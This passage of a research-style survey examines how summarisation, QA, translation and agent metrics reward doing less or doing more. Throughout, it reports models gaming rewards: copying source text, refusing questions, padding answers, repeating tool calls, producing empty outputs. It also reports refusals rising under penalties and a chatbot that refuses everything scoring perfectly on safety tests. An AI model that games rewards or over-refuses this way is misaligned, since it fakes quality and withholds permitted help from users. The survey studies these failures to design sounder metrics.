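| GRPO with a KL penalty | 60.0 | 39.2% | 92.3% | 14.7% | 28.5% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 36.9 | 11.8% | 92.0% | 64.5% | 67.4% | 20.2% |

Plain GRPO produced answers of about 14 words, most of them copied. Copying raises the score because copied sentences rarely lack support. In a separate set of answers with human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences lacked support, compared with 12.2% of sentences the model wrote itself. At those rates, an answer that is 40% copied would score about 92%, and an entirely copied one about 98%, even if the model's own sentences were no more reliable.

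Each penalty reduced one way of gaming the reward but increased another. The KL penalty kept copying near its original level, but refusals more than doubled. With the copying penalty, the model declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions. Matching preference pairs only partly worked here too. When Pham and colleagues used DPO on pairs with nearly equal amounts of copying, the share of copied text still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%, compared with 53.4% without matching.

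The contrast with Chen and colleagues is consistent with the idea that the extra 1 prevents collapse, but it does not test that idea, because the two studies used different models and units, and Chen and colleagues' model had no passages to copy. A direct test would train the same model twice, once with the 1 and once without it.

Pham and colleagues' own remedy credits each sentence separately, and only if the passages support it, the model hasn't copied it, and the question alone doesn't establish it. Training then compares each sentence with all the sentences the model produced for that question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, this cut the median error rate among sentences the model wrote itself by 38% and raised the median number of those sentences that were supported by 46%.

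The method would need changes for summaries. A new sentence about the weather could get as much credit as one about the fire exit, and an exact copy of the inspector's warning would get none, even though it is the most useful of the three to the building's manager.

Recent reports of the same collapse in summarisation are hard to find, and Roit and colleagues' smallest model remains the clearest case. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem in a model trained to summarise information about users from several sources. One version of the reward depended on the probability that a prediction based on the summary assigned to the correct answer. With this reward, the summaries focused on users' activities and included little from the other sources. Facts that barely changed the prediction added almost nothing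 to the reward, so training did little to encourage the model to include them.

### Padding under recall rewards

If the reward counts only what an output covers, the model learns to add text. In *EAT YOUR PRECISION*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should do. The standard reward is the weighted share of rubric items that the answer satisfies, which is a form of recall.

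Answers' coverage of the rubric rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but their average length almost quadrupled. Precision, which the researchers defined as the share of sentences that were necessary and factually correct, fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. A GPT-5.4 judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 3.1% of the time. The damage was smaller on science questions, where answers grew by two-thirds and the trained model's win rate was 38.6%.

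Most rubric items require an answer to include something, and only a few require it to leave something out. After training, the medical answers met far more of the inclusion items, but the share of omission items they met fell slightly, from 40.4% to 37.2%.

*One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in a simpler setting, tool use. A model answers chemistry questions by calling programs, for example to look up a compound's molecular weight. Each question has a reference list of the calls needed, which averages 3.15 calls. When the reward was the share of the listed calls that the model made, the model learned to make 18.33 calls per question, about half of them repeats.

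Recall reached 98.3%, but precision was 19.7%, and in 97% of cases the model used all its allowed calls without answering. With F1 as the reward, the model made about 3.1 calls per question and always finished. Three versions of the F1 reward gave this result, so the model very probably made the extra calls because there was no penalty for them.

The opposite pressure appeared in some of the F1 runs. One smaller model, trained without a preliminary round of imitation training, ended with 93.1% precision but 77.3% recall, so it still left out more than a fifth of the calls it needed. Recall was even lower before training, at 73.8%, so the F1 reward did not cause the omissions, but many remained after training.

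### Making extra text cost something

*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that learned to list many emotion words when asked to identify someone's emotions, because more words gave it more chances to match the correct ones. Its designers added a length penalty that lowered the reward when the list was too long.

*SUMONE* (2026) uses a length penalty for summaries of an AI agent's history. Its training method hides parts of the history, has a model reconstruct them with the help of the summary, and scores each reconstruction for precision and recall. The reward is:

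reward = average of (precision + recall) − λ × summary length ÷ maximum length

Precision doesn't discourage padding here because it measures the accuracy of the reconstruction, not the content of the summary. The designers expected that without the length penalty, the model might keep most of the history. As with any length penalty, a high λ would reward dropping facts that take many words to state.

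Researchers who use a length penalty need to check for omissions as well as padding. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) included such a penalty in its reward, and two of its authors read 200 of the resulting summaries to check for gaming through repeated topic words. They found no excessive repetition, but a summary without it can still leave out a key fact.

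Ryu and colleagues tried to penalize irrelevant text without penalizing length itself. They first added two items to each rubric, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. This had little effect. Answers remained about three and a half times as long as the original model's, and the win rate was 4.3%.

Their proposed reward, FORK, measures precision sentence by sentence and combines it with rubric recall in an F score. A language model matches sentences to rubric items, and each item has one credit, split equally among the sentences matched to it. If five sentences in a summary of the inspection report said that the fire exit was blocked, each would get a fifth of a credit for that fact. The language model also sets a threshold for each answer, and sentences whose credit falls below it count as unnecessary. Repetition therefore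 lowers precision, which it doesn't do in factuality checks that count every supported claim.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Rubric recall | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Rubric recall with two extra items | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| FORK, with F1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The lengths are probably in characters, since training limited the model to 2,000 tokens. Compared with the standard reward, FORK lowered recall by about three points but more than doubled precision. Its answers also beat the original model's under a second judging prompt. All of these evaluations relied on language models. Precision also depended on the rubric, so a fact the rubric's writer overlooked could count as unnecessary.

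How the reward combines precision and recall also affects what the model leaves out. When Ryu and colleagues used the ordinary average of precision and recall instead of F1, precision was slightly higher, at 55.3%, but recall was only 26.2%. F1 depends more on whichever of the two is lower, which in these runs was recall, so it gave the model a stronger incentive to cover the rest of the rubric.

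## Can omissions be measured directly?

Ryu and colleagues could reward coverage because every training question came with a rubric. Most summaries don't come with a rubric, so measuring omissions requires judging both salience (which facts in the source belong in the summary) and coverage (whether the summary contains them).

Coverage is usually the easier judgement. Most people would agree that summary B contains the fact "the fire exit is blocked". Salience is harder to judge because it depends on the reader. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a contract, where the seller and the buyer may care about different details. Kahl and colleagues think this explains some of the omissions their physicians reported. The charting tool used one fixed prompt everywhere, although emergency physicians and primary care doctors look for different things in a record.

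Salience also depends on the length allowed, because a fact that belongs in a 60-word summary may not deserve space in a 12-word one.

### Matching the summary to a list

The Pyramid method and atomic content units rely on people to list facts and look for them in the summary. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, give most of this work to a language model. The list of key facts comes from people if possible, and otherwise from the model. For each key fact, the model decides whether a reader could infer it from the summary, and gives the numbers of the sentences that convey it. Separately, it checks each sentence for factual errors. This produces three scores:

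- faithfulness = sentences without errors ÷ all sentences in the summary
- completeness = key facts found in the summary ÷ all key facts
- conciseness = sentences that convey a key fact ÷ all sentences in the summary

Suppose the inspection report has 20 sentences, five of which state the key facts, and summary A has six sentences, each making one claim. The table also shows two ways of copying the whole report.

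| Output | Sentences | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Copy of the report | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Copy joined into one sentence | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

B's omissions lower its completeness score, and the ordinary copy loses points for conciseness. But conciseness is measured in sentences, not words, so replacing the report's full stops with semicolons would give the copy a perfect score on all three measures.

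Song and colleagues tested FineSurE on news summaries by 25 systems, using GPT-4 as the judge. Its completeness scores had a correlation of 0.69 with scores calculated from human annotations, compared with 0.48 for ROUGE-1 and 0.31 for G-Eval. FineSurE had an advantage in this test because it used the same human-written key facts as the scores it was compared with. When GPT-4 also wrote the key facts, the correlation fell to 0.57.

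GPT-4 did better when it judged only coverage. It agreed with people about whether a summary contained a listed fact at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, about the same as the 0.66 among the human annotators. The model judges that did little better than chance on omissions in clinical notes had no such list, which may partly explain their poor results.

The three scores can also rank systems differently. When Song and colleagues used FineSurE to compare eight language models on 100 news articles, GPT-4o was the most concise, but it scored below the older GPT-3.5 on both completeness and faithfulness. GPT-4 Turbo was the most complete.

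### Asking questions about the source

QuestEval replaces the list with questions. It measures recall in three steps:

1. A program picks out the names and nouns in the source, and a language model writes a question that each one answers.
2. A second model, the weighter, estimates the probability that each question is important.
3. A question-answering model tries to answer each question from the summary alone, and estimates the probability that the summary contains no answer.

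If W is a question's weight and u is the probability that the summary doesn't answer it, then:

recall = Σ W(1 − u) ÷ Σ W

Suppose the inspection report produces ten questions, one for each fact. The weighter gives each of the five questions about key facts a weight of 0.8 and each of the others 0.2, so the weights add up to 5. Summary A contains answers to four key questions and one minor one, so its recall is 3.4/5, or 0.68. Summary B contains the answer to one key question and scores 0.16. With equal weights, A would score only 0.50, because leaving out the weather would lower the score as much as leaving out a safety problem.

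The weighter learns which questions are important from existing summaries. Scialom and colleagues labelled a question about a news article as important if the article's human-written summary answered it. The weights therefore reflect what the editors of those summaries usually included, so a reader with different priorities would need another weighter.

Learned weights raised QuestEval's correlation with relevance ratings only slightly on the *SummEval* summaries, from 0.375 to 0.392. The distinction between important and unimportant questions still seemed meaningful. Summaries that left more of the important questions unanswered tended to get lower relevance ratings, with a correlation of −0.34. The share of unimportant questions a summary answered had almost no connection with its rating.

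QuestEval's recall gives a summary credit for answering a question even if the answer is wrong. For the story about the Buckingham Palace guard, one question asks where the Changing of the Guard took place, and a summary that wrongly names St James's Palace still gets credit. Scialom and colleagues chose this rule because comparing words would reject correct answers that are worded differently, such as abbreviations. They rely on a separate precision score to catch errors and combine the two scores as F1.

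### Tracking kinds of fact

An evaluator can track whole categories of information, such as places or sums of money, instead of judging individual facts. An informal analysis posted on a discussion forum in 2026 applied this method to two news summarisers, BART-large and a smaller model trained to imitate it, DistilBART. Each category had two yes-or-no variables, which were whether an article contained that kind of information and whether the summary preserved it. The coverage ratio is the mutual information between the two variables, divided by the entropy of the first. It is close to 1 if knowing whether the summary preserved the information removes nearly all uncertainty about whether the article contained it, and 0 if it removes none.

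On 1,000 articles, DistilBART had a slightly lower ROUGE-L score than BART-large (0.232 against 0.240) but a higher coverage ratio in all six categories. The largest gap was for money (0.293 against 0.210). Across the two models and four prompts, higher ROUGE-L scores went with lower coverage of places, amounts of money, dates and numbers. The analysis suggests that BART-large paraphrases more, which makes its summaries resemble the references but loses details.

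This is weak evidence of a general pattern, because it comes from eight combinations of prompts and closely related models. The analysis also doesn't report summary lengths, so DistilBART may simply have written more. Unlike a recall score, the ratio uses a yes or no for each category, so it can't show whether a summary kept the one sum of money that mattered.

### Changing a fact in the source

*COVERAGE-TRACE* changes one fact in the source and measures the drop in the average log-probability of the unchanged summary's tokens, without searching the summary for the fact. The drop should be larger if the summary states the fact. For example, a meeting transcript said nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well. One summary repeated "nearly three quarters", while the other said only "a large share". The researchers changed the figure in the transcript to two thirds, one half and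 one third in turn, and averaged the effects.

They tested the method on 80 such pairs of summaries, one containing a chosen fact and the other omitting it. They measured success by AUROC, another name for the AUC used to test factuality checks. Here it is the probability that a summary without the fact gets a higher omission score than one with it, so 0.5 is chance. The method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 with four language models. The best alternative, an entailment model that compared the summary with the fact, scored 0.640.

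The result depended on changing the right fact. Replacing facts using instructions for a different example lowered AUROC to between 0.533 and 0.553, and deleting an unrelated passage was almost useless as a test. Deleting the target fact worked about as well as replacing it once.

However, the method responds to wording as well as meaning. If the source says "simple" and an editor changes it to "straightforward", a summary containing "simple" may become less likely even though the meaning is the same. When the researchers subtracted the effect of such harmless changes, AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. A summary that paraphrases a fact could therefore look like one that omits it.

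Averaging over words may also make a longer summary seem to omit facts it contains. Suppose that changing the fact about the fire exit lowers the total log-probability of the words describing it by 1.2 and leaves the other words' probabilities unchanged. The average effect would be 0.10 per word for the 12-word summary B, but 0.02 for the 60-word summary A. For a 300-word copy of the report, it would be 0.004, so the copy might seem to omit the fact. The experiment did not test this, because the two summaries in each pair differed only slightly.

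Many of the omissions were also losses of precision, such as "several years" in place of "six years". *COVERAGE-TRACE* does not solve the problem of salience, because someone still has to choose which fact to change. Twelve of the 80 pairs had construction errors, though excluding them made little difference to the scores.

### Learning salience from past summaries

Doctors have been summarising patients' hospital stays for decades, and these summaries form a large record of what doctors judged important. Lin and colleagues use the summaries to train OmitEHR, a program that looks for omissions in summaries written by language models.

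One study used notes from 5,000 hospital stays at one academic medical centre, containing about 2.9 million sentences. GPT-5-mini compared each sentence with the doctor's summary of the same stay. It classified 5.9% of the sentences as stated directly in the summary and another 30.5% as reflected indirectly. A smaller model then learned to predict, from the notes alone, which sentences a doctor's summary would reflect.

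To check a new summary, OmitEHR ranks every sentence in the notes by predicted salience and keeps the top 100. A language model checks whether the summary covers each of these, and the program flags any that are missing. The 100-sentence limit fixes the cost of the coverage check however long the notes are. A check cost between $0.03 and $0.13 and took less than 20 seconds on average.

Two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also reviewed ten from a pipeline that used GPT-5-mini to judge salience.

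| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini for salience |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (56%) | 83 (33%) |
| Confirmed by both | 71 (28%) | 17 (7%) |
| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR's advantage came from its lower-ranked candidates. Of its first-ranked candidates, 48% were confirmed by at least one clinician, compared with 52% of the other pipeline's. The clinicians also saw a short explanation of each candidate written by a language model, which may have influenced them. They saw no control sentences known not to be omissions, so the study can't show how often they wrongly confirmed a candidate.

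Judging whether information was important enough to include was harder than judging whether the summary already covered it. Both clinicians rejected 109 of OmitEHR's candidates, and they gave the same reason for 68 of them. Of those 68, they rejected 59 because the information wasn't important enough and only nine because the summary already covered it. The clinicians also often disagreed about whether a candidate was a true omission, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

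These results measure the precision of the flags, not their recall. Measuring recall would have required the clinicians to read about 580 sentences per stay to find every omission. The program probably missed some omissions, because the top 100 sentences included only 52% of those labelled as salient in an average stay. Many of the other salient sentences may have repeated information from the top 100, but the program never checks a fact that appears only below that cut-off.

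Past summaries are also an imperfect guide to what matters. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, found that some clinicians' summaries lacked detail and that one had a significant omission. If doctors regularly leave out something important, a model trained on their summaries will learn to treat it as unimportant.

### Which error is more common?

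The 47% omission and 42% hallucination figures for emergency department summaries come from *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025). Emergency medicine residents compared summaries of 100 visits with the original notes, which had a median length of about 800 words. They counted information absent from the note as a hallucination and information that contradicted the note as an inaccuracy.

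| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 370 | 235 |
| Summaries with an omission | 50% | 47% |
| Summaries with a hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| Summaries with an inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |

GPT-3.5 wrote over 50% more text than GPT-4 but omitted relevant information about as often. The extra text also left more room for errors.

Hallucinations and inaccuracies are both unsupported claims. Between 42% and 52% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one such claim, depending on how many contained both kinds, so omissions were not clearly more common. But the test may have exaggerated how often GPT-4 hallucinates. In 15 of the 48 hallucinations that the reviewers described, GPT-4 had filled a gap left when identifying details were removed from the note.

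One physician also rated each of GPT-4's errors for potential harm, from 0 to 7. Omissions averaged 0.67, inaccuracies 0.70 and hallucinations 0.42. The most dangerous error was a hallucination that attributed a patient's vertigo to a stroke, when the actual diagnosis was a migraine. The next most dangerous were two omissions, one of a stroke alert and one of an eye pressure measurement.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower rates from 450 clinical notes, 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for hallucinations. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences for that study and considered 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect care. Asgari and colleagues' 2024 preprint lists every author as affiliated with Tortus AI,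 a company that makes software for writing clinical notes.

Most of the apparent gap between the two studies' hallucination rates could come from counting different units. The 450 notes averaged about 29 sentences. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and the errors are independent, about 35% of notes would contain at least one, not far below GPT-4's 42%. The omission rate is harder to convert because an omitted fact isn't one of the note's sentences. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

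Summaries written by people can show a similar imbalance. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' own notes averaged 4.90 out of 5 for correctness but 4.16 for completeness. The language model's notes scored 4.52 and 4.00. Omissions appear to be at least as common as hallucinations in most of these evaluations, but GPT-3.5 is an exception, and which error is more common may change again with newer models.

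### Can a system game an omission measure?

A summary that copies the whole source omits nothing, so OmitEHR would flag nothing and QuestEval's recall would be close to 1. QuestEval's precision would not penalize the copy, because copied text passes factuality checks easily. A coverage score therefore needs a length limit or a separate score for conciseness. A 60-word limit would also rule out the 300-word sentence that gets full marks from FineSurE.

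A system can save space within a length limit by being vague. OmitEHR flags a sentence only if the summary doesn't reflect it even indirectly, and a summary can cover a sentence indirectly while leaving out a value, a time or a method. A similar program checking summaries of the inspection report might not flag the blocked fire exit if a summary said "There are problems with the exits." Lin and colleagues found that a quarter of the sentences they checked for coverage were covered only indirectly. FineSurE is stricter because it counts a key fact as covered only if a reader can infer the fact itself from the summary.

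*Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) points out that FineSurE's completeness and conciseness scores don't directly assess whether a summary is true. The sentence "The fire exit is blocked, and the gas supply passed its test" would get full credit for the first half, and the second half would not lower either score even if it were false. Only a factuality check could penalise it.

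A system can also tailor its summaries to the list. If an evaluator uses the same five questions for every inspection report, on exits, lifts, gas, wiring and the roof, a system can score perfectly by answering those and leaving out everything else, even a handrail that has come off the wall. Adding a sentence about the handrail to summary A would lower its conciseness score from 4/6 to 4/7, because the sentence matches nothing on the list.

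A learned salience model has no fixed list of facts to memorise, but a system trained against it could still learn which kinds of fact the model ranks low. These will include hazards that past summaries rarely mentioned, either because the hazards seldom occur or because earlier writers missed them.

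## Which other metrics reward doing less, and how can a metric avoid it?

In question answering, translation, mathematical reasoning and tests of AI agents, systems can also raise their scores by doing less. The metrics that allow this have one of three structures. Suppose a system faces N tasks, gets C right and W wrong, and skips the rest. Its effort, E, might be measured in words, tokens or steps, and λ is the penalty per unit of effort.

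| What the metric does | Formula | What gets the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only errors | 1 − W/N | Attempting nothing |
| Averages over attempts | C/(C + W) | Attempting only the safest tasks |
| Charges for effort | C/N − λE | Stopping at once, if λ is large enough |

Several other metrics can reward a summary for saying less. A check that fails a summary for any unsupported claim counts only errors, so a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to fail. Claim precision is the share of a summary's claims that are supported, so leaving out doubtful claims can raise it. A length penalty lowers the score of a longer summary even when the added text is accurate.

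### Counting only errors

τ-bench tests how well AI agents handle users' requests, such as changes to airline tickets. Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, for example changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned empty responses passed these tasks. It passed 38% of all the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. On the benchmark's retail tasks, the empty agent passed only 6%, probably because fewer of them are impossible.

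On an impossible task, the benchmark in effect checks only that the agent has done nothing wrong, so the empty agent passes without looking up the ticket or telling the customer why she can't change it. The GPT-4o agent presumably completed some tasks that required action, but the overall pass rate doesn't show how many.

A test can also make doing nothing the right answer to every question. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a method for making models decline questions when they lack evidence. One of its tests has 100 questions, all without evidence, so the score is the share of questions the model declines. A program that printed "abstain" every time would score 100%. The paper presents this test only as a measure of how reliably the method makes a model decline. A separate test included answerable questions, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrongly declined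 10% of them.

A chatbot safety test that contains only dangerous requests also rewards doing less, because a chatbot that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. An evaluator can avoid this by adding harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program, and counting needless refusals.

A lower error rate can still reflect a real advantage if the model is just as informative. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of models' factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave accurate descriptions in 38.8% of their replies. Llama hallucinated in 30.0% and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma only about 3%. But the error rate alone would rank a model that declined every question above both. Some models declined very often, such as GPT-5-Mini at 49.7% and GPT-oss-20B at 55.9%, and *KGHaluBench* warns that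 declining too much can severely limit a model's usefulness.

### Averaging over attempts

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions with one correct answer each. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One of the benchmark's measures, "correct given attempted", is C/(C + W), where C is the number of correct replies and W is the number of incorrect ones. A model that answered one question correctly and declined the other 4,325 would score 100% on this measure.

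The ranking of real models depended on the measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 44.5% of the questions it attempted, compared with under 39% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o attempted almost every question and gave more correct answers overall. The last column of the table subtracts the incorrect answers from the correct ones.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | F-score | Correct − incorrect |
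|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 8.2 | −14.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.4 | −22.6 |

The F-score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on the questions it attempts and the share of all questions it answers correctly. It prevents a model from scoring well by declining nearly every question, but it encourages guessing. Wei and colleagues prove that a guess with at least a 50% chance of being right always improves the expected score.

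The actual cut-off is lower. The F-score simplifies to 2C ÷ (C + W + N), so, as with F1@K, an extra answer helps whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For GPT-4o, that cut-off is about 19%, so guesses that are wrong four times out of five could raise its score.

### Charging for effort

Machine translation provides an extreme example from 2019. A neural translation model scores each possible translation by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each additional token lowers the total, as with likelihood scores for summaries. An empty translation contains only the end-of-text token, so its score has just one term.

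*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a program that searches for the translation a model ranks highest out of all possible translations. Listing them all is impossible, but a partial translation's score can only fall as it gets longer, so the program abandons one as soon as its score drops below that of the best complete translation found so far.

In a test on 2,169 English sentences, a model that translated into German gave its highest score to an empty translation for 51.8% of them. This happened more often with longer sentences, including almost all of those with more than 40 tokens. A larger model still did so for 25.8% of sentences.

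Users had not seen this because ordinary systems search less thoroughly. They usually use beam search, which keeps only a few partial translations at each step, and they worked partly because this search failed to find the translation that the score ranked highest. When it kept ten, beam search missed the highest-scoring translation for 57.7% of the sentences, but it never produced an empty translation and reached a BLEU score of 30.3, compared with 2.1 for the exhaustive search.

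A translation model can rank an empty translation first even though its training data contained none. According to *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020), one cause is label smoothing, a training technique that deliberately makes models less confident. It lowers the probability of each correct token by about five percentage points. If each token of a 20-token translation would otherwise have a probability of 0.90, the whole translation would have a probability of 0.12. At 0.85 per token, that falls to 0.04, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.05 would rank higher.

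Developers have more recently encountered the problem in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. A model trained only for correct answers gets the same reward whether it uses 50 tokens or 2,000, so developers often subtract a penalty for length. The effect on accuracy depends partly on which answers they penalize.

Suppose writing out the working costs 0.30, and a correct answer earns 1. The table compares a hard question with an easy one.

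| | Hard question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right without working | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Chance of being right with working | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Expected reward without working | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Expected reward with working, charge on every answer | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Expected reward with working, charge on correct answers only | 0.21 | 0.67 |

If the penalty for working applies to every answer, the model scores higher by guessing on both questions. If it applies only to correct answers, the working raises the score on the hard question, because the model usually gets that question wrong, and wrong answers are not penalized. On the easy question, skipping the working still scores higher, even though it lowers accuracy by 15 points.

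*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) cites evidence that penalizing length only in correct answers can make training more stable, but describes the reason as an open question. The arithmetic above may be part of it. This change does not solve the whole problem. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a formula that penalizes length only in correct answers, and reports that simply combining a length penalty with a reward for correctness often makes models worse. One cause it identifies is a mismatch between the penalty and the question's difficulty. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) describes a "length collapse" during this kind of training as a form of gaming the reward. Its remedy is to make the reward for conciseness depend explicitly on the result. On Qwen2.5-7B, this gave 8.1% higher accuracy and 19.9% shorter output than training for correctness alone.

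*DLER*, a 2025 paper from NVIDIA, attributes lost accuracy to poor optimisation during training rather than to length penalties themselves. It uses the simplest penalty, cutting off any response that exceeds a limit, and fixes several problems in the training method. It reports that responses became over 70% shorter while accuracy surpassed all previous baselines. A cut-off may also be safer than a penalty for each token, because a model gains nothing by writing less than the limit allows.

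Some tasks also need little written reasoning. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a length penalty improved accuracy on a task with only two possible answers. The penalty and the paper's own method for shortening reasoning together raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.6% and cut average output from 34 tokens to six. The researchers suspect a length penalty would be harder to balance in long-form writing.

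### When is doing less right?

When a system can't answer a question reliably, it should usually abstain, and a metric that penalizes every omission can discourage this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that benchmarks have made hallucination worse in this way. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

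OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, though it made almost three times as many errors.

Suppose instead that a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and no answer earns zero. If a system's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

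p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is above zero only when p is above 0.5, so the system should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong and decline otherwise.

In a hypothetical test of ten questions, a system has a 90% chance of being right on four, 60% on three and 20% on three. The table shows its expected results if it answers all ten, leaves out the three least certain, answers only the four safest, or answers none.

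| Questions answered | Correct | Wrong | Correct ÷ 10 | Correct ÷ answered | Wrong ÷ 10 | (Correct − wrong) ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

A different strategy scores best on each of the four measures. The system gets the highest accuracy over all questions by guessing at everything, and the highest accuracy on attempts by answering only the safest four. It gets the lowest error rate by answering nothing. With a one-point penalty for errors, it scores best by answering seven and skipping only the questions it would probably get wrong.

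A 50% threshold is too low for some purposes. If a wrong answer loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when p, the chance of being right, is above L/(1 + L). A penalty of three points therefore sets the threshold at 75%, and a penalty of nine sets it at 90%. With a three-point penalty, the best strategy in the example becomes answering only the four safest questions, which averages 0.24 points per question.

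The right penalty for an error depends on the use. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. They propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when they carry a high one. Without that instruction, a model may decline only because it is working from a different penalty than the evaluator's.

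The same paper shows how ranking by accuracy can discourage a useful way to reduce errors. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each SimpleQA question twice and declined if their two answers were inconsistent. This reduced both errors and correct answers for all four, so each model would have dropped on a leaderboard that counted only correct answers.

For a summary, declining means leaving out a claim. If each key fact earns one point and each unsupported claim loses L points, summary A of the inspection report scores 4 − L and summary B scores 1, so A scores higher only when L is below 3. If A's unsupported claim is that the gas supply passed its test, a penalty above 3 seems reasonable, and B's brevity would then be an advantage.

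Penalising errors doesn't remove every reward for declining to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used the one-point penalty in a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions. The index runs from −100 to 100, and only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had one of the two highest accuracies, at 39%, but it got about 49% of the questions wrong, so its index was about −10. A model that declined every question would score 0 and rank fourth, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

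They consider this rare in practice, since every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. Training models on the index could make it more common. A model that can tell which answers it is likely to get right would still score higher by giving those than by answering nothing. But a model that is right 40% of the time and can't tell its good answers from its bad ones would score best by answering nothing, which might also be safest for a user who would act on the answers.

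### Five outputs to score first

Before adopting a metric, an evaluator can test it on outputs that no reader would want. Five are easy to produce for summaries:

- an empty output
- the single safest claim
- the beginning of a good summary, cut off partway
- a verbatim copy of the source
- a good summary with padding added

If any of these scores as high as the good summary, a system could learn to produce it. The table applies the test to the inspection report. The good summary is A. The cut-off version contains only A's first two sentences, which both state key facts. The padded version adds about 40 words to A, in four trivial sentences from the report. The table sets F1 to 0 for the empty summary.

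| Output | Words | Claim precision | Key-fact recall | F1 | F1, with a 60-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Empty | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safest claim (B) | 12 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A, cut off | 20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Copy of the report | 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | rejected |
| A, padded | 100 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | rejected |

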